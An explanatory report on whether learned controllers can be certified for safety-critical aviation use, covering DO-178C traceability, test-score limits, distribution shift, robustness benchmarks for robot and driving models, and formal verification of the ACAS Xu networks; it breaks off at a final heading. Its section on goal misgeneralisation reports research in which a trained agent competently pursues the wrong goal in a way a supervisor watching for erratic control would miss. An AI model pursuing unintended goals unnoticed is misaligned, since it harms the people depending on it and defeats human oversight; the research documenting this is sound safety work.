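# Can AI systems that behave unpredictably in novel situations be certified for safety-critical use?

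## What safety certification asks for and where learned controllers fall short

Safety certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets stated safety requirements. An airliner must be certified before it may carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Other industries allow self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules.

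Aviation developed its methods for certifying software for programs that people write as rules. A learned controller is software that steers, warns or decides in a physical system, and engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. Most learned controllers are neural networks.

How much evidence an authority wants depends on what could go wrong. NASA's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003) defines software as safety-critical if its failure or a design error could put human life at risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for large aeroplanes, uses the term more narrowly, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic if it happened when the aircraft needed them.

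### Severity, rates and assurance levels

The same guidance divides failures into five classes by their effect and sets a permitted rate for each. Industry standards also assign the component an assurance level, written as a letter, which determines how rigorously developers must build and check it.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
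| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
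| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The rate is an average over the working life of every aircraft of a type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulate 50 million hours, so a failure at the catastrophic limit would have about a one in twenty chance of happening even once. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, and an assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each condition then gets a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion hours, which is far too low a rate to demonstrate by testing. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

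Software fits awkwardly into this scheme because its failures have no obvious rate to count. A pump's maker can count how often it wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the wrong input arrives. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study with members from aircraft makers, the FAA and NASA, points out that aviation safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. They assume instead that if developers work with the rigour the assurance level requires, no design error will survive to cause the hazard. The FAA explains that it relies on process because exhaustive testing can catch the errors in a simple system, but in a complex one engineers either cannot determine all the states or cannot run enough tests to cover them.

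So a level A rating means that the software's developers followed the industry's most demanding process, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of one per billion hours. The steps in that process matter a great deal for neural networks.

### One function from requirement to test

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. Its principle, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

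Suppose a team is writing the software that unlocks an aircraft's thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If the reversers opened in flight the aircraft could crash, so the software belongs at level A. The team starts with a written requirement: the software shall unlock the reversers only when there is weight on the wheels, the altitude is below 10 feet and the thrust levers are at idle. Designers break this into low-level requirements, such as which sensor supplies the altitude and how often the program reads it. A programmer then writes a few lines of code built around one decision with three conditions. Each line refers to the low-level requirement it fulfils, and each low-level requirement refers to the original requirement.

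Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. The weakest measure is whether every statement ran. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires proof that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the reversers, four of the eight possible combinations suffice: one with all three conditions true, where the reversers unlock, and three with a single condition false, where they stay locked. Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that software for safety-critical functions on airliners must meet this strictest measure. Many of the developers they surveyed thought it difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

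Coverage measurement is expensive, but it can reveal code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer left in a line that unlocks the thrust reversers whenever a maintenance switch is on. No test written from the requirements would run that line, so the coverage measurement would show a gap. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that such a gap means either that a requirement is missing or that the code does something nobody specified.

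Code coverage works as evidence only if the tests come from requirements. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski objects to a sales pitch for measuring coverage from startup. This may count half the code as covered before the system reaches a steady state, which raises the percentage without showing whether the code does what it should.

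Together, the trace and the coverage measurement support two claims: the software does what its requirements say, and it does nothing else.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. It can be used for tasks for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

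Engineers can still write the top-level requirement for a neural network, such as how reliably it must find a runway and from what distance, but they get stuck on the more detailed requirements below it. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian or a car, and there is no good answer. In practice, the training examples take the place of the specification. Redman and colleagues judge them an inadequate substitute, because a training set may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs to come. Treating the data as the specification also leaves no standard against which to judge the data incomplete. If the training set contains no wet runway at dusk, it specifies nothing about that case, and a network that fails there has broken no requirement.

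Learned controllers also fail the requirement that code be traceable to requirements. An auditor can print every weight in a network, but nobody can pick one weight out of a million and name the requirement it serves. Tracing backwards from code to requirement is meant to show that no part of the code serves an unwanted purpose, and nobody can show this for the weights.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result is uninformative. The reverser code takes different paths for different inputs, so it matters which paths the tests took, but a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that all neurons do some work on every input, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage, which is an extreme form of Romanski's complaint.

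*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) checks a sign-recognising network against each DO-178C objective for level C. Some objectives can still be met. For example, a test data set can show coverage of the network's requirements. But the paper reports problems with the objectives that guard against unintended behaviour. It finds it practically infeasible to identify the requirements that arise during design, and finds no relevant metric for test coverage of low-level requirements. It leaves out statement coverage because the result would not be representative.

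Networks lack the evidence that the chain provides, and good test scores do not replace it. This does not show that networks are unsafe, because the chain is one means of gaining confidence and others may exist. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which consists of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People often describe the problem as neural networks being non-deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European standards group for AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. The term conflates three questions: whether the same input always gives the same output, whether anyone can predict the output for an untested input, and whether the system keeps changing after approval.

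Most neural networks are repeatable. Their weights are fixed once training ends, so the same input goes through the same arithmetic and produces the same output. Language models are often an exception because they usually generate text by random sampling, so identical inputs can give different outputs. Moving a network from the computers that trained it to the small processor on an aircraft can also change its results slightly unless engineers control the transfer. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) denies that a trained network meets the same-input, same-output assumption at all, quoting earlier work for EASA that found the link between requirements and implementation to be statistical. But that finding is about how the network was produced, and a program produced by statistical methods can still be perfectly repeatable when it runs.

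The hard part is predicting a network's output on untested inputs. In rule-based code, a few tests can cover many inputs because those inputs follow the same path. For example, the reverser software makes the same comparison at 300 feet as at 3,000. A network's inputs can't be grouped this way. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,000 different values, and testers will try only a tiny fraction of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that networks' outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" and that similar inputs get consistent responses. This is true on average for inputs like the training data, but not for every input. Redman and colleagues report that even slight changes can produce unexpected and wrong outputs.

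A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the inputs it receives in use. Snow, fog, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor can each cause it. This shift can happen even inside the declared domain, where the system is supposed to be safe. For example, a maker may declare a domain that includes rain but train the model on pictures from a dry summer.

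For now, regulators avoid systems that keep learning in service. An authority's finding applies to the version it examined, so if the weights kept changing, the aircraft would soon be flying a controller that nobody had assessed. The FAA therefore distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with the learned kind, a frozen model whose parameters no longer change once it is in service. Freezing the model does not solve the foreseeability problem, because an engineer can still not know what a frozen, repeatable network will do in fog.

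### What the standards bodies concluded

In 2021, EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American bodies that write many of the aviation industry's standards, jointly produced a statement of concerns. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), issued on 30 April, reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE published the same document as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) and describes it as an analysis of why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the statement concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. Besides the broken chain, the statement's concerns include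 gaps in training data, behaviour that engineers and users cannot explain, and the difficulty of fitting a component with statistical error rates into a conventional system.

Five years later, EUROCAE still lists the replacement standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the regulators and companies writing it have not agreed on what would suffice for A or B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA, again recommends new AI-specific standards.

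One alternative to a prescribed process is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The idea is not entirely new to aviation, since an FAA report on a NASA project called Explicate '78 set out the assurance argument already implicit in DO-178C. For machine learning, the FAA and NASA are considering arguments built on three "overarching properties". The intended behaviour must be right and complete, the implementation must match it under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the implementation must do no unacceptable harm. The last property matters most for neural networks because it lets a developer prove that anything extra is tolerable instead of proving that nothing extra is there. However, Redman and colleagues noted in 2020 that the industry had no accepted method for arguing how much confidence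 such a case deserves.

Whether a neural network can be certified depends on its function, how bad a failure would be, and what kind of evidence the authority will accept in place of the chain. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot decides and a bad suggestion does little harm, so the function is level D. Collins submitted its design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way for it to show compliance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) covers a much harder function, networks that help keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The paper assumes level A and sets out the safety arguments, but the system is hypothetical and the work did not certify anything.

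## Experiments in which learned controllers passed their tests and failed in new conditions

A developer who cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements can still test the network. Good test results support a claim about how often it will fail, and the failure rate they support is easy to calculate. But the calculation assumes that the network will operate in conditions like those in the tests.

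### What a test score guarantees

Suppose engineers run a frozen model on n test cases and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, limits how far the true failure rate is likely to lie above the observed one:

P(true rate − observed rate ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is set to 0.05, which gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)). With 10,000 cases, t is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Engineers who observe failures in 0.1% of cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.3%. The inequality requires no knowledge of how the model works, which makes it attractive for networks that nobody can interpret.

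This bound is loose when failures are rare. If the model never failed in 10,000 cases, an exact calculation puts its true failure rate below 0.03%. But even with the exact calculation, it would take about three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

Both calculations assume that the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the situations the system will meet in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard test result as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about other data.

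A few unfamiliar situations can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 1% of the situations in service are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails in half of those and in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, which is six times the tested figure. The margin of error from 10,000 test cases is wide enough to include this rate. But if the engineers run a million cases of the same familiar kind, the upper bound falls to about 0.22%, well below the true rate.

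Such failures would be less likely if the test data resembled the conditions of use, but this is hard to check. For EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, completed in 2024, three contractors looked for ways to show that a data set is complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen relevant factors and tried the most promising methods on aviation tasks, including inspecting aircraft for damage. They found that no method was sufficient on its own and that every method needed expert interpretation.

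### Equal scores, different models

Engineers also can't tell from a test score which of many possible models they have built. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on test data similar to the training data. Such a process does not determine how the chosen model will behave in other conditions.

In the main experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same pictures with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation between copies of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4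 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on distorted ones, so engineers could not have used the usual test to pick the copy that handled distortion best.

The researchers repeated the exercise with a model designed for clinics that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions' results differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave confidence estimates that were almost equally reliable on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

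These results show that chance differences in training decided how each copy behaved. Unsuitable training data would not explain them, because all the copies should then have shown the same defect. Approving a training procedure is therefore not enough for certification. An authority that has examined one network knows less than it might think about the next network trained the same way, so a retrained network needs its own stress tests.

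The 2020 models were small by current standards, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a larger network that had first learned from 300 million images. This network was more accurate on every test, but the accuracy of its copies still varied about twenty times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary images.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

A model that acts, rather than only labelling pictures as a classifier does, can fail in a different way in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate this kind of failure experimentally. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

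Their best-known test used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The computer generates a new layout for each level, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

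In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right. To test whether it was heading for the end wall instead, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent carried on through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions does nothing sensible. Under their definition, the agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its path is more probable if the agent is modelled as pursuing some goal than as a mechanism with fixed reactions. In a small grid world where they could calculate both probabilities, an agent that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for an agent that had lost its way.

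The distinction matters for safety because a machine that has lost its skill often visibly wobbles, stops or hits something early. A machine with the wrong goal moves smoothly, so a supervisor watching for erratic control would not notice the problem. Langosco and colleagues add that such an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the risk from an incompetent agent is limited to accidents.

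Later work confirmed the result. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, found that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because many coins lie on the route. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive. An agent trained with an alternative method got the coin in 65.42% of levels and turned back for coins it had missed. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help consistently improved its results, but when the request depended on that internal state, it came only after the agent had already gone wrong. A network's own signals may therefore fail to reveal new inputs in time during operation.

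### Robot arms after a change of scene

CoinRun is a simple video game, and the agents trained on it were small. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build them from models pretrained on large collections of images and text, so one might expect them to work better in new conditions.

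Researchers often test learned robot controllers, called policies, on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The best policies succeed more than 95% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these policies, changing one condition at a time: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction or the amount of image noise. The table gives success rates for three of the ten and for a newer policy from *ΔWAM* (October 2026).

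| Policy | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| UniVLA (2025) | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.0% | 31.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

Scores in the first column do not help predict scores in the others. The newest policy has almost solved the problem of a changed starting pose, on which its predecessors failed, but it handles rearranged objects worse than OpenVLA-OFT does. Other results from 2026 are just as uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% under new lighting and 69.7% with a moved camera. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the π0.5 policy reaches 84.6% across all the changes together, compared with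 69.6% for the best existing policy in Fei and colleagues' comparison. The paper's own policy drops from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large, including camera moves of up to 75 degrees. Smaller moves can do similar damage. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) moved the camera by at most about 38 degrees in any direction, with limited changes to its distance and aim, and UniVLA's success rate fell from 93.9% to 3.8%. They also found that a network with about half a million parameters matched the 93.9% that UniVLA, with 7.5 billion, achieved on the unchanged tasks. The smaller network received a number identifying the task instead of the instruction, so a high score on LIBERO evidently requires neither a large model nor the ability to follow language.

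A moved camera mostly causes a loss of skill, because the policy no longer maps camera images to the right movements. Changing the instructions exposed a failure closer to the one in CoinRun. Rewording them did surprisingly little harm, so Fei and colleagues deleted them, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks barely changed. They then changed an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup so that it named the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success on tasks altered in this way fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to perform the original task. In training, the scene alone had been enough to identify the task, so the policy could succeed without using the instructions.

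Testing each change separately can also miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. Sawada and Kasahara ran six policies from identical starting states, first with each of six changes alone and then with all six at once, in 62,400 simulated attempts that included some with no changes. With mild changes, the policy VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the combined tests. In three quarters of those failures, it had passed all six separate tests from the same starting state. Policies also sometimes passed the combined test after failing a separate one. These two effects can cancel out in the average. For OpenVLA-OFT under medium changes, 27% of cases switched between success and failure, while the overall rate moved by only a quarter of a percentage point.

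Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, found the same masking on longer household tasks, where one camera change left average success unchanged although 8 of 80 matched runs ended differently. This complicates a certification plan that tests rain, dusk and a dirty lens separately. Passing all three tests does not show that a system will work in rain at dusk with a dirty lens, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of conditions.

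### Driving models that depend on cues

Driving models show most clearly a third problem, dependence on a cue that stops being reliable. This can lead to either of the other two failures. The CoinRun agent relied on the coin's usual position and learned the wrong goal, while a car that relies on traffic cones to recognise roadworks may be unable to avoid roadworks that have no cones.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a situation familiar from training and the other contains an altered version of it. Nothing else differs, so a drop in performance on the second route points to the alteration. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The success rate of SimLingo, a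 model built on a vision-language network, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

Some of the alterations were tiny. At a construction site, the researchers removed the main warning sign and left the obstruction in place, and the combined score of a model called TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 out of 100. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the warning sign, even though the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Both models had learned to change lanes in response to particular equipment, not to avoid whatever occupies the lane.

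Other alterations required behaviour that was rare in training. Some models failed to stop reliably when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. When people walked along the lane, SimLingo collided with them in 87% of runs, often while its language output described a car or cyclist that was not there. The four best models all scored zero when a wall, usually with a photograph of a road on it, stood across the road. One of them had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and should detect a wall regardless of the picture on it.

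The models were much better at slowing down for something unfamiliar ahead. When the researchers replaced pedestrians with animals or put stickers on stop signs, the combined score fell by only 7.2% on average. The scenarios were also solvable, since a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes. Its developers had extended it to handle exactly these situations, however, so this does not prove that written rules generalise better.

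Driving models can ignore instructions too. *Language2Drive* (2026) gave several systems pairs of feasible requests for the same scene, such as to pass a vehicle or to follow it. In 93.2% of successes in the main CARLA tests, the system carried out one request but failed the other. In a test with only one request per scene, these successes would have counted as following instructions.

Scores on Fail2Drive have since risen quickly. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) improved on SimLingo's results in altered scenarios through further training. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) surrounds a driving model with a system that manages it during the drive. In November 2026 it reported 75% success on altered routes and 95% on familiar ones with the driving model BridgeDrive. Its best result was 94% on altered routes and 99% on familiar ones. These systems had been through a third stage of accumulated changes, so their scores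 show an ability to handle the unforeseen only if the test scenarios did not influence those changes.

All this evidence comes from simulation. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in the simulator as necessary but not sufficient for robustness outside it, and they do not claim that their failure rates carry over to real roads. The operating records of driverless cars are better evidence of performance on real roads.

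### How far more varied training closes the gap

A developer could reply that these failures come from narrow training data and that broader data will prevent them, and there is good evidence for this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

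Robots can also be trained to cope with new camera positions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Real-world results were less consistent but also showed an improvement. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a physical robot to treat views of the same moment from different cameras alike. From camera positions it had never used, the robot closed a laptop lid in 30 of 30 attempts, put a battery in a box in 23 and took headphones off a stand in 14. With an ordinary training method, it succeeded 17 and 5 times on the last two tasks. With familiar cameras the two methods were practically equal, at 79 and 80 successes out of 90, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

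The kind of variety matters, however. Fei and colleagues' varied training raised success only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started from a different pose. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained robot policies on many tasks at once in simulation and found that they improved even on tasks outside the training set. The gain grew with the number of training tasks, but it also depended on whether those tasks had to be solved in different ways. Variety also has limits. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth of generalisation and physical precision as largely separate, so a robot that works in any kitchen may still be unable to insert a tight-fitting plug.

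*RoboPocket* (2026) summarises earlier work by Hu and colleagues, who found that robots' performance in new settings follows a power law in the variety of training environments and objects. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on up to 16 kinds of object and likewise found steady but diminishing gains. Under a power law, each doubling of variety removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If that fraction were a fifth (an invented figure), reducing failures from 10% to 0.1% would take about 21 doublings, or roughly two million times as many environments. That rate of improvement may be tolerable for a robot that tidies kitchens, but it is a poor way to reach the failure rates that aviation demands.

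A model still needs to be examined even when its training data are better controlled. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) give a statistical guarantee that limits the share of unsafe examples in a training set. They state that the guarantee certifies the data, not the policy trained on them. They measure the policy's safety but do not bound it.

More varied training also changes what a test measures. Fei and colleagues produced their varied demonstrations with the same automated methods they used to create the test conditions, so a moved camera was no longer a new kind of situation for the retrained policy. This improves safety, but only for the changes somebody thought of. To calculate the overall failure rate in the earlier example, an authority would need to know how often the remaining unfamiliar situations occur and how often the model fails in them. It cannot estimate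 either number from data that contain no such situations.

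## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification can, within limits, cover the situations that tests leave out, by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. One of the most popular subjects for such proofs is a set of small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

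### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems newer than the one large commercial aircraft must carry. The designers of ACAS Xu modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain measurements, instead of writing the turning rules by hand. A computer then calculated the best advice for a great many situations in advance, and in flight the system looks up this advice in a table.

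The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for computers certified for aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that 45 networks can replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that compression by neural networks alone loses some of the data. They describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

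The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Researchers reduced the time to nine fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

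Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and about 13,000 weights in total. The neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

An engineer could check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for all the values between the entries. Katz and colleagues note that earlier developers simulated 1.5 million encounters, but argue that this cannot rule out faults because a network's inputs are continuous.

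### Proving a bound on a toy network

A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout that range. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. The verifier refutes the property if it finds a counterexample and proves the property if it shows that none exists.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

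y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying out values of x will not turn up a violation, but a proof has to cover all of the infinitely many values. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
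3. The sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is true, but it does not prove that y stays below 1.5. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x fixes this. If x is zero or more, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y equals x and is at most 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so y equals −x and is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the property holds.

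In each case, every neuron is fixed as either on or off, and the network is a linear formula that standard methods can solve exactly. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the splits

Reluplex puts off splitting neurons into their on and off cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron only after correcting it five times.

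On the toy network, Reluplex would search for an input that makes y at least 1.5. It might begin with an output of 1 from ReLU(x), which requires x to be 1, and an output of 0.5 from ReLU(−x), which requires x to be −0.5. Correcting either neuron therefore makes the other wrong. After five corrections, the algorithm splits on the sign of x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves that no such input exists.

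Two other techniques reduce the amount of searching. Reluplex narrows the possible range of each variable during the search, and a neuron whose input can only be positive needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. When the algorithm reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split that caused it. If the cause was the fifth of eight nested splits, it can discard the later three together.

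Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple problems about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. None solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that one might expect a sensible collision-avoidance system to have. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one.

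| | Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
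| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
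| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already hinted at the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

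The researchers also tested local robustness, meaning that changing an input by up to a given amount doesn't alter the advice. At one input, they found a change of size 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change up to 0.025 could. Such proofs take much longer for larger changes. At another input, the proof took six seconds for changes up to 0.01 and four hours for changes up to 0.1.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest that includes the same ten properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks. Three of the 13 tools settled all 186 checks, including those that Reluplex could not finish, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each check was limited to 116 seconds, although the tools had the advantage of graphics processors.

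The best tools now bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed range, and split only if the bounds are too loose. In the toy network, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so this method proves the property without splitting. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) instead extends Reluplex itself to convolutional networks, which are often used to process images.

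### From correct advice to avoided collisions

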